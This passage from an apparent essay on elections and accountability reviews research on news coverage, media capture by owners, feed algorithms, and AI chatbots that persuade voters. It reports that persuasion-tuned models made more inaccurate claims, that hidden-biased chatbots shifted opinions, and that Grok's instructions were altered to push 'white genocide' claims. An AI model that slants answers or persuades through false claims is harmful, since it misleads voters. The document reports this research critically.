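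The effects are modest, since legislators missed only about three fewer votes in every thousand. Attendance and bills also reveal little about corruption. Coverage made incumbents safer, raising their electoral advantage from roughly 4 points to 5. More coverage may therefore make a legislator more likely to lose votes over an abuse, but also let her lose more votes and still win.

Television may do less than newspapers to inform voters about their representatives. Snyder and Strömberg found no sign that television informed voters in this way. But Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2022), in *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives*, found that voters knew more about their representatives in smaller television markets, where each station has fewer representatives to cover.

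### Busy news days

In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the American government sent the storm's victims no relief. A similar storm had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

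Eisensee and Strömberg used such coincidences in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) to study 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster during the Olympic Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the network news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief, although the Games do not affect how much help victims need. For disasters that were only just newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 points (standard error about 25). The effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some catastrophes were certain to receive aid with or without coverage, and many small disasters were certain not to.

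Coverage also depended on the type of disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, likewise found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures in 135 million articles from 123 countries. If news about domestic government follows the same pattern, an official whose neglect slowly poisons a river has less to fear from voters than one whose neglect causes a bridge to collapse.

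Disaster victims abroad can't vote in American elections, and Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why officials responded to news of the disasters. Officials may have expected pressure from citizens, hoped for good publicity, or taken coverage as a sign of what the public cared about. Any of these would give an official a reason to prefer that the public not hear about an unpopular act, and one way to make that more likely is to act on a day when other stories fill the news.

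Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested whether Israel timed its military operations against Palestinians between 2000 and 2011 to attract less news coverage. Attacks were more likely on the day before a predictable event, such as a major sports fixture, dominated American news. The researchers found no such pattern for natural disasters, which nobody could have planned around. The pattern appeared for attacks with heavy weapons, which carry a higher risk of civilian deaths, but not for targeted killings, which the military had strong reasons not to postpone. They explain that reports on the day after an attack were much more likely than same-day reports to tell the personal stories of civilian victims.

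These tests are strong evidence that the timing was deliberate, but the audience was the American public, not the voters who could remove the Israeli government. Evidence that politicians use timing to hide things from their own voters is mostly anecdotal. On the afternoon of September 11, 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, wrote to her superiors that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Somebody leaked the memo, which caused a scandal.

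### After a local newspaper closes

More than two American newspapers close every week, and more than half of counties now have few or no local news outlets (Dudley, 2026, *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed*). Some of the most direct recent evidence on how officials respond comes from a study by Joshua Khavis, Hoon Ki Ha and Jesse Norris, described in *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026). They compared police agencies in counties that had lost a newspaper with agencies in nearby counties that had not.

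Overall crime rates didn't change after a newspaper closed, but police classed more rape cases as unfounded, meaning false or baseless. Death rates didn't change either, but officials recorded more deaths as suicides and fewer as homicides. Both changes make an area look safer. Khavis thinks misreporting poses less risk to officials' reputations and careers when no newspaper is covering them.

Unlike missed votes and sponsored bills, false records are an abuse that officials try to hide, so the study is more relevant to restraining power. But it relies on statistics rather than reviewing individual cases. A failing local economy may cause a newspaper to close, and could also lead to more suicides or leave the police less money to investigate rape. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Voters also don't directly control most police chiefs, because mayors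 or councils usually appoint them.

The closure of the Cincinnati Post at the end of 2007 avoids part of this difficulty, because a contract had fixed the date 30 years earlier. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2011) studies the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the paper most. In the year after the closure, fewer people ran for local office, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell. Turnout was still low almost three years later, though the other effects had diminished.

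Incumbents became safer when a newspaper closed, although Myers found that coverage helps them. Newspapers make incumbents better known, but they can also bring attention to unknown challengers. Which effect is larger may differ between a town council and a state legislature.

Losing a newspaper may also make voters less likely to judge officials as individuals. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway found that split-ticket voting, in which a voter supports one party for president and another for the Senate, was less common in communities where a newspaper had closed. They suggest that people there relied more on party labels. A senator whose voters consider only her party would lose few votes over her own misconduct.

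### Who else sets the agenda

Editors can't make anyone read what they publish. Dudley describes a 2026 study by Jianing Li and Michael Wagner of 2,063 people in 295 counties. People without a local newspaper also followed mainstream national news less and turned to more partisan sources. Those who did so were more likely to believe false claims by politicians on their own side. The study can't rule out every other difference between people with and without a local paper as an explanation. But if an official's supporters all follow outlets that ignore her abuses, she may lose few votes even if other outlets cover the abuses widely.

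Some events reach the public whatever editors prefer. The Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 was too large for any network to ignore, and people notice rising prices or a power cut without a reporter's help. Coverage matters most for what people can't see for themselves, such as the terms of a government contract and most abuses of office.

Politicians also influence the news. McCombs and Shaw noted that the media's emphasis in 1968 reflected to a considerable degree what the candidates were emphasising. The American intervention in Somalia in 1992 is one of the most cited cases of news driving foreign policy, but Eisensee and Strömberg quote a study which found that influential politicians had spoken out about the crisis before television covered it. This influence can help an opposition expose an abuse or help a government shift coverage to another subject.

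Governments can't always hide an unpopular decision behind other news. On July 13, 1994, the day Italy qualified for the football World Cup final, Silvio Berlusconi's government passed an emergency decree that freed hundreds of politicians accused of corruption. Berlusconi also owned the country's main private television channels. Even so, anti-corruption prosecutors in Milan protested on television, the public was furious, and the government withdrew the decree within days.

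### One contract and three amounts of news

The governor's prison contract shows how much difference news coverage alone can make. He expects 54% of the vote, and 60% of his supporters would dislike the contract if they knew about it. If the error in his forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points, his chance of winning is about 84%.

If nobody reports the contract, he loses no votes over it. If a newspaper reports it once, a year before the election, perhaps a third of the supporters who would dislike it see the story, and one in twenty of those still cares enough on election day to switch. He loses about half a point. If newspapers and television cover it every day until the vote, 90% of those supporters might hear of it and one in five of those who hear might switch, so he would lose almost 6 points.

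The table shows the results when the next term is worth 100 to him and his discount factor is 0.8. All the figures are invented.

| Coverage | Expected vote | Chance of winning | p | Largest gain the vote deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| One story | 53.5% | 81% | 0.03 | about 3 |
| Daily until the vote | 48% | 32% | 0.52 | about 41 |

The same share of voters would object to the contract in every row, but the rows differ in how many of those voters know about it and how much weight they give it when they vote.

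The governor has to decide before he knows how much coverage he will get. If he expects a 10% chance of daily coverage, a 10% chance of a single story and an 80% chance of no coverage, the vote deters him only from gains of up to about 4. He would therefore go ahead with a contract worth 10 to him, although certain daily coverage would have deterred him from one worth four times as much.

Reporters also need new material to cover a story every day, which a court hearing, an auditor's report or a rival's speech can provide. An inquiry into the contract can therefore make the governor more afraid of the voters even if it never leads to a penalty.

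## What owners of media, platforms and AI assistants can do to a vote

A governor who fears daily coverage of his prison contract might try to win over the people who decide what gets covered. Newspapers and television channels have owners, and so do the social media feeds and AI assistants that many people now get their news from. Researchers call it media capture when a government or private interest controls what news outlets report, through ownership, bribes, advertising or regulation.

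To change the result of an election, an owner must first change what his outlet carries. Its audience must then keep watching and come to believe something different, and enough of them must vote differently to change who wins. Most studies test only one or two of these steps. The evidence that owners change content is much better than the evidence that they change results.

### The price of silence

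Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, added news outlets to the kind of model that Barro and Ferejohn built. Voters decide whether to keep an incumbent, but they know only what the media report. If the incumbent is bad, the outlets may obtain proof, and she can then offer each outlet something to suppress the story. Outlets cannot invent stories, and a report by any one of them informs every voter.

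An outlet that prints the story attracts a bigger audience and so earns more. It earns an extra *a* if it is the only one to print the story, but only *a*/*n* if all *n* outlets do. The incumbent has no reason to pay any outlet for its silence unless all of them will keep quiet. Each outlet therefore knows that if it refuses the money, it will be the only one with the story and will earn *a*. So the incumbent has to pay every outlet *a* rather than *a*/*n*.

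Paying an outlet also costs her more or less depending on how easily she can get money or favours to its owner. If a benefit worth 1 to the owner costs her τ, she buys the press when

***n* × τ × *a* < *r*,**

where *r* is what re-election is worth to her. Suppose *r* is 100, an exclusive story is worth 10, and τ is 2. Each outlet then costs her 20. She can silence four outlets for 80, but six would cost 120, so she leaves them alone and takes her chances with the voters. If she does silence them, p in the deterrence condition falls to zero.

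Who owns a news outlet affects τ, which measures how hard it is for a government to influence that outlet. If a family owns only a newspaper, a politician has few ways to reward it that would not look like a bribe. If the family also makes cars, she can help it by restricting car imports. The carmaker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, and at various times after the Second World War Italy restricted car imports from Asia, subsidised new cars and invested heavily in roads. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to influence, unless they have protections like the BBC's, and private outlets with many shareholders to be the hardest.

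Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. The president or prime minister had been in office for 12.4 years on average where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The average was 10.8 years where a few newspapers dominated the market, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because a ruler who has already escaped the voters' control has plenty of time to take over newspapers.

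The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. A single honest outlet may be too small to inform everyone, and some owners care about politics as well as money.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

In the 1990s the secret-police chief Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, made them sign receipts, and filmed many of the meetings so that nobody he bribed could betray him without exposing themselves. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare how much he paid to overcome each check on the government.

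Each month, Montesinos paid more than $3 million for television, less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress, and about $250,000 for judges, though the records for judges are incomplete and that total is partly a guess. The most popular channel alone received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2's $500,000 contract allowed him to review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval.

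The prices fit Besley and Prat's argument. Montesinos paid only 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, and three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to win a case. If one politician asked for too much, Montesinos could go to another. But any one widely watched channel could expose him, so he had to pay all of them. Television owners may also have wanted more because they were richer than judges, although most of their channels were deep in debt, which would have made the owners easier to bribe.

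McMillan and Zoido give another reason for the high price. Someone who sees a scandal on a popular channel knows that millions of others have seen it too, and people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them. This may also help explain why public audits reduced Brazilian mayors' votes when private flyers did not.

Montesinos could punish an owner who refused. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. After the channel reported on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, and with it his legal right to own a television channel. The punishment led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the United States House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos usually preferred to pay owners.

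Montesinos didn't bother to bribe outlets he considered too small. In one recording, he dismissed the newspaper El Comercio because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. El Comercio owned Channel N, a cable channel with tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000, Channel N repeatedly broadcast a film of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. The bribed channels then began showing it too, and the government collapsed.

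Peru's Channel N brought down Fujimori's government by airing a film of a bribe, but only three and a half months after he had won a third term in an election that many observers thought he had rigged. During the campaign, the channels that most Peruvians watched had ignored his opponents. Montesinos remarked of one rival's press conference, "No television channel aired the press conference. It never existed." The case is often cited as proof that one free outlet can bring down a corrupt government, but few journalists ever obtain such good evidence.

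### Paying with advertising

A government can legally reward friendly outlets by buying advertising from them. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) compared where state-owned and private companies in Hungary advertised, since a private company has good reason to advertise wherever its customers will see it. Under right-wing governments, state-owned companies bought far more space in government-connected newspapers and on government-connected billboards than private companies did, and more than circulation could justify. They found no such tilt under left-wing governments.

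They then looked for what the government got in return. The best evidence comes from February 2015, when the businessman Lajos Simicska, who controlled the leading pro-government newspaper, broke publicly with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The newspaper had carried less about corruption than its opposition rival, but after the break it no longer did. Because the coverage changed when the owner's relations with the government changed, readers' tastes are unlikely to explain the difference.

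This is strong evidence that a government can buy an owner and that the owner will then change the news. Szeidl and Szucs did not test whether the changed coverage affected voters' opinions or votes. A government that relies on one owner for most of its favourable coverage has only one person to keep happy, but the quarrel shows that it loses a great deal if they fall out.

### Owners who want different news

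An owner may change the news for his own reasons. Comparing outlets with different owners makes this hard to measure, because a newspaper may be conservative only because its readers are. Sales of existing outlets provide a better test, because a sale changes the owner without immediately changing the audience.

In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large American company with a conservative reputation, bought 14 local television stations, ten of which produced their own news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) used transcripts from 743 stations to compare those ten with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. The share of coverage devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics. The stations also used more of the phrases typical of Republican members of Congress,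 a shift of about one standard deviation of the variation across stations.

Viewer demand apparently did not drive this change. Audiences at the new stations fell slightly, though too little to rule out chance, and Sinclair's older stations had somewhat smaller audiences than their local rivals. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, notes that the stations lost viewers in Democratic-leaning areas and gained a few in Republican-leaning ones. Sinclair could afford smaller audiences because one studio can supply national stories to all its stations, while each station needs its own reporters to cover a town council.

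Ten stations are a small sample, and other owners may make different changes. *Media Consolidation*, a later analysis of purchases by several large groups, reports that new owners changed local coverage a lot, with some increasing it and others cutting it.

The French evidence covers far more broadcasting. Vincent Bolloré, a billionaire with interests in transport, energy and advertising, took control of the media company Vivendi and its three television channels in 2015. In *Hosting Media Bias* (2024), Cagé, Hengel and colleagues recorded who appeared on 2.1 million French television and radio shows between 2002 and 2020, and classified guests by their politics. From September 2017, the radical right's share of political guests' speaking time on Bolloré's channels was 5.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Its share on other channels was 7.6%. In an earlier version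 of the paper, Cagé and colleagues put the increase on his news channel, CNews, at nearly 15 points by 2019–20.

About half of French presenters in the data were still on the same channel a year later, and Bolloré's takeover lowered that share by 15 percentage points on his channels. Journalists were especially likely to leave, and many who left disappeared from French broadcasting. Those who stayed invited more guests from the radical right, and Bolloré had to pay almost nothing extra for their cooperation, according to *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025). Few journalists in a shrinking industry could threaten to take a job elsewhere.

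A boycott of the channels by left-wing guests would have produced the same figures, but the researchers found little sign of one. They regard their evidence about votes as only suggestive.

Other owners seem to behave similarly. French media groups often own one channel that covers a lot of politics and another that covers very little, but a group's channels tend to favour the same parties. So a viewer who switches channels may still be hearing from the same owner.

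### What Fox News did to votes

The best-known evidence on whether media content affects votes comes from the early years of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel. It began broadcasting in October 1996, and by the 2000 presidential election cable companies carried it in some towns but not yet in similar towns nearby. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared how the vote changed in more than 9,000 towns and found that the Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available.

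Most people in those towns never watched the channel, so its effect on those who did was larger. Cagé (2022) cites DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how many people watched. Because the channel reached only a minority of households, DellaVigna and Kaplan put its effect on the national vote at no more than about 0.2 points. But George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency, so they thought the channel's effect had probably been decisive.

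Cable companies might have added Fox News first in towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked for this and found little sign of it, but Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) dealt with the problem better by using the channel's number in each town's cable lineup. People flicking through channels watch the low-numbered ones more, and a channel's number in each town is largely an accident of history. Where a favourable number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

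Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose channels they agree with and gradually adopt more of the channels' views. In this model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican presidential vote by about 0.5 points in 2000, 3.6 in 2004 and 6.3 in 2008. The later figures are less reliable than the 0.3-point estimate because they depend on how the model adds up years of viewing and assume that nobody would have started a similar channel. But the growth is plausible, because by 2008 Fox News had more viewers and its coverage was more conservative.

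### Who owns the channels and feeds now

Several of the most influential outlets have changed owners. In August 2025 David Ellison's company Skydance completed its purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS News, with money from his father Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, in a deal that would put both news organisations under one family's control.

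The first purchase needed approval from a federal regulator. Weeks before the approval came, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which President Trump accused CBS of editing an interview to help his opponent. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated. Either way, Besley and Prat would expect a company that needs the government's permission for a merger worth billions to be easier to influence than one that only publishes news.

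Ellison made Bari Weiss, the founder of an opinion website he had bought, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025 she held back a report on Venezuelans whom the government had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The reporter called the decision political, while Weiss said the story needed more work. CBS broadcast it in January. Editors often hold stories for good reasons, so a single case proves little. Measuring an owner's influence requires studying thousands of broadcasts, as the French study did.

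Oracle is also among the owners of TikTok's American business. Congress had required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the business or leave the country, and in January 2026 a joint venture took over. Oracle and two investment firms hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture is responsible for retraining the system that selects videos for American users. According to the Pew Research Center, about one in five American adults regularly got news on TikTok in 2025. The 15% stake gives Larry Ellison's company a role in two quite different ways of reaching the same voters, though it does not let him decide what they see on TikTok.

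Elon Musk controls both a social media platform and an AI assistant. He bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In 2025 he merged it with xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, and in 2026 he brought both into his rocket company, SpaceX.

In France, Bolloré's CNews has become the most-watched of the four main rolling news channels, though its average audience share is only 3.4%. A former presenter recalls rivals switching to its stories within minutes (Rose and Stargardter, 2026, *Bolloré's CNews gives far-right a bullhorn as French presidential election looms*). By influencing what other channels cover, an owner can reach people who never watch his own. Bolloré denies interfering, though he told a parliamentary inquiry that he sometimes suggested topics and people. CNews's coverage favours the far-right party that leads the polls for April's presidential election. That party promises to privatise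 public broadcasting, which could help Bolloré. His critics think he and the party are moving towards an exchange of favours, but nobody has shown that they have an agreement.

Regulators have limited means to respond. In *Plurality of thought and opinion*, the French broadcasting regulator Arcom reports that it examined CNews's programmes from March 2025, found "a clear and persistent imbalance" and served formal notice on the channel, with penalties possible for further breaches. Merger law has mostly ignored owners' political influence. When Vivendi sought to buy the publisher and broadcaster Lagardère, an article on VoxEU objected that the European Commission would consider only the effect on competition and disregard Bolloré's political influence. The Commission approved the purchase in June 2023, on condition that Vivendi sell a book publisher and a celebrity magazine. Since August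 2025, a new European law has required member states to also assess how media mergers affect pluralism.

### Feeds

Social media companies choose which news to show through a ranking system, or feed algorithm, that determines which posts each user sees first. Owners can change it quickly. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk's engineers had altered X's system to promote his posts after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. It is harder to determine how such changes affect users.

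The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. They gave a random part of each group a feed with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. Over three months, the users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political opinions, hostility to the other party and knowledge of politics did not measurably change.

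This result is weaker evidence that algorithms matter little than many people took it to be. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around that election, so the algorithm that users gave up may have been showing them less misinformation than usual. They had also used it for years, and if it had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not change them back.

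A newer experiment on X supports that second explanation. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) recruited nearly 5,000 active American users in 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change people's views.

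The researchers found a likely reason for this. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations, and users began following the activists and kept following them after the ranking stopped. Yet the ranked feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one, and the researchers did not test whether anyone voted differently. The experiment also cannot show whether Musk intended the effect, because a system that promotes whatever gets the most replies might favour activists without anyone planning it.

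Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the ranking of posts on X during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. For ten days, some of about 1,250 participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and others saw more. Seeing fewer made participants' feelings towards the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points cooler. A platform's owner could therefore probably make voters slightly angrier at each other in less than two weeks.

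### Assistants that argue

An AI assistant can answer each person's objections, which a newspaper or a feed cannot do. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in three real campaigns by asking voters to discuss the election with a chatbot instructed to support one of the candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

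These are points on a 100-point scale of preference, not percentage points of the vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Even so, the American effect was several times as large as the effect researchers had measured for typical campaign advertisements, and some of it remained a month later.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 AI models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the person made little difference. Extra training in persuasion, which raised a model's effect by up to about half, and an instruction to fill its answers with facts and evidence helped much more. With everything combined, a conversation moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 among those who had disagreed at first. In the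 conversations that the researchers followed up, between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later.

Models tended to make more false claims as they became more persuasive, and about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive version were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the false claims themselves persuaded people. A likelier explanation is that a model told to produce as many facts as possible runs out of good ones. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries.

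In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters because it measures what people did, while most earlier results rely on what people said just after a conversation.

All these experiments paid or recruited people to take part in a political discussion. Few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot from the other side, and those who would may be unusually open to changing their minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on traditional campaigning in American general elections and estimated its average effect on voters' choices at about zero. Even if a chatbot were more persuasive than traditional campaigning, a campaign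 would still have to get people to use it.

### Assistants that answer questions

The company that owns a popular assistant has no such difficulty, because people come to it with their questions. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed British voters after the 2024 election and found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. They also ran experiments in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

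AI assistants can help voters inform themselves. Someone who would never read a party's manifesto can ask an assistant what the party proposes for her pension, and ask again if she does not understand. An assistant can also tell her about an official's record whenever she wonders about it. This may help with two problems that protect officials at elections: voters forget what officials did, and a single vote has to cover many issues.

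An AI assistant helps voters only if its answers are right. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from popular assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Assistants have improved since then, but people who ask one see a single answer instead of the several sources they would usually see if they searched for themselves.

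An owner could slant that answer without telling the assistant to argue for a side. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave about 300 Americans a chatbot to consult on unfamiliar political questions, and some received a version with a hidden liberal or conservative bias. Their opinions moved towards the bias, even when it went against their party. The experiment was small, and its questions were obscure, so the effect would probably be weaker on a choice between two famous candidates. It might be stronger in a race for judge or utility commissioner, where many voters know nothing about the candidates.

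An owner can change an AI assistant's answers by editing its standing instructions, whereas Bolloré's changes took two years and involved a strike and many departures. For some hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things. Its developer, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions.

Users noticed because Grok kept raising the subject in public. A subtler change would be much harder to catch. Everyone can see what a newspaper prints, so a rival can complain or correct it, but conversations with an assistant are private and the next person may get a different answer. Outside researchers can ask an assistant the same questions thousands of times and publish the pattern in its answers, but they cannot easily see what it tells a user whose history it remembers.

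Besley and Prat's model applies well to companies that own AI assistants. Only a few assistants are popular, and their owners want data-centre permits, export licences and defence contracts, so a government has many ways to reward them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An order like that might encourage fairness, or it might make companies careful not to offend the people who interpret it. But the defence in the model still works as long as voters can check an assistant against newspapers, search engines and rival assistants, because a government that wants to keep something quiet then has to reward all of them.

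### From a few points to control of an election

None of the measured effects would let an owner choose the winner of an ordinary election. An owner's influence on the result depends on how many voters he reaches, how many of them he persuades, and how close the race is.

Suppose two candidates are tied in the forecasts, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, as for the governor in the previous section. Half of an owner's audience would otherwise vote against the candidate he supports. The table shows that candidate's chance of winning if the owner persuades 5% or 20% of that half.

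| Share of voters the owner reaches | Votes gained at 5% | Chance of winning | Votes gained at 20% | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 points | 52% | 1 point | 60% |
| 30% | 0.75 points | 57% | 3 points | 77% |
| 60% | 1.5 points | 65% | 6 points | 93% |

Only the last case comes close to control, and it requires an unusually persuasive owner who reaches most of the country. The assumptions also favor the owner. If four-fifths of his audience already agree with him, as is common for a partisan channel, he has far fewer people to convert.

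Owners with opposing politics may offset each other's influence. The United States has left-leaning channels as well as Fox News, and each may win back votes that the other gains for its side. Audiences can also leave. When Jeff Bezos stopped the Washington Post from endorsing Kamala Harris in October 2024, more than 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions within days, but he did not change his mind. An owner who lives off a newspaper has to please its readers, while a billionaire can accept the losses in exchange for influence.

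Rivalry protects voters less when one owner has several outlets. Andrea Prat (2018) argues that regulators should measure a media company's power by its share of voters' attention across everything it owns, rather than treating newspapers, television and websites as separate markets. By that measure, a family with two television news organisations and a stake in a video feed could be powerful even if none of the three dominated its own market.

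Silvio Berlusconi probably came closer than anyone to testing how far a media owner can sway the vote in a large democracy. He owned private television channels and, as prime minister, also had influence over Italy's public ones. He won in 1994, lost in 1996, won in 2001 and lost again in 2006. But the 2006 margin in the lower house was about 25,000 votes out of 38 million, so he would have stayed in office if his channels had moved even a tenth of a point more of the vote.

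Close races are common enough for small shifts in votes to matter. A half-point shift across a country changes the result only in the few constituencies where the winner led by less than a point, but those seats can decide who has a majority. Usually nobody can tell in advance which elections will be that close. An owner who wants to influence politics therefore has a reason to keep trying to sway voters, and politicians have a reason to stay on good terms with him even when his support would probably make no difference.

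An owner can also protect an official without persuading anybody, by keeping a story from voters. With daily coverage of the prison contract, the governor expected to lose almost 6 points, which was enough to deter him from any gain worth up to about 41. If a friend owns the outlets that half the voters rely on, and those outlets leave the story out, the governor loses only about 3 points and is still the favourite. The vote then deters him only from gains worth up to about 19.

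## How far elections reach companies and their owners

Voters can remove a governor who gives a friend a prison contract, but they have no vote on who runs the friend's company. They can constrain the friend only by getting elected officials to pass a law and other officials to apply it.

### From a vote to a company

Suppose a company sells employers an AI system that screens job applications and rejects anyone who has spent a year out of work. No law forbids this. A voter who wants it stopped must first help elect a legislator who agrees, and that legislator must get a law passed. An agency must then turn the law into detailed rules, and someone must inspect the system, prove that the company broke the rules, and impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

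Because voters judge a candidate on many issues at once, a legislator can ignore hiring software and lose almost no votes, and one who does care may still fail to pass anything. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced a bill to require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. His voters evidently didn't hold the bill against him, but Utah still has no such law.

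Legislators can also weaken a statute before an agency has done much to apply it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the federal Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

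Enforcement is the hardest step for voters to watch. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed was smuggling restricted chips to China. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after the story broke, Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Voters could not have judged the transfer when it happened, whatever the reason for it.

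Large companies have further advantages at this stage. The European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, cited in Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), observes that they move easily across borders, while enforcement is split among many small, poorly funded agencies, each limited to one territory and one subject. Veitch himself argues that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether, because an AI system is not a legal person and its acts are neither legal nor illegal. This seems too strong, since the law has long held owners responsible for their animals and machines, and it can hold a developer responsible for a model in the same way. His argument is stronger for software that runs on computers nobody in particular controls.

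An official who abuses office risks the next term. A company has no term to lose, so the deterrence condition needs a different right-hand side. The law deters a profitable practice only if

**R ≤ δ × s × F,**

where R is the company's gain, F is what the penalty would cost it, and s is the chance that every link in the chain holds. If each of the four links has an even chance, given the ones before it, s is about 0.06. A penalty of 100 then deters only gains of up to about 6, even before discounting for delay.

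The threat of punishment is weaker still for a practice that is lawful today. New statutes rarely punish what a company did before they took effect, and the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. If the screening system earns 10 a year and the rules take five years to take effect, the company keeps 50 whatever voters think. The prospect of a new law may still lead the company to behave better earlier, either to persuade legislators that they need not act or because redesigning the product later would cost more.

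### Power that does not come from votes

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any democracy with a market economy. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them to do things, but it can't easily order them to build a factory, so it has to make building one attractive. If it considers a rule that companies dislike, some will invest less, without needing to threaten anyone or coordinate. Unemployment then rises, and voters blame the government.

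On this account, the vote gives business some of its power. Officials fear what companies might do because they fear how voters would react.

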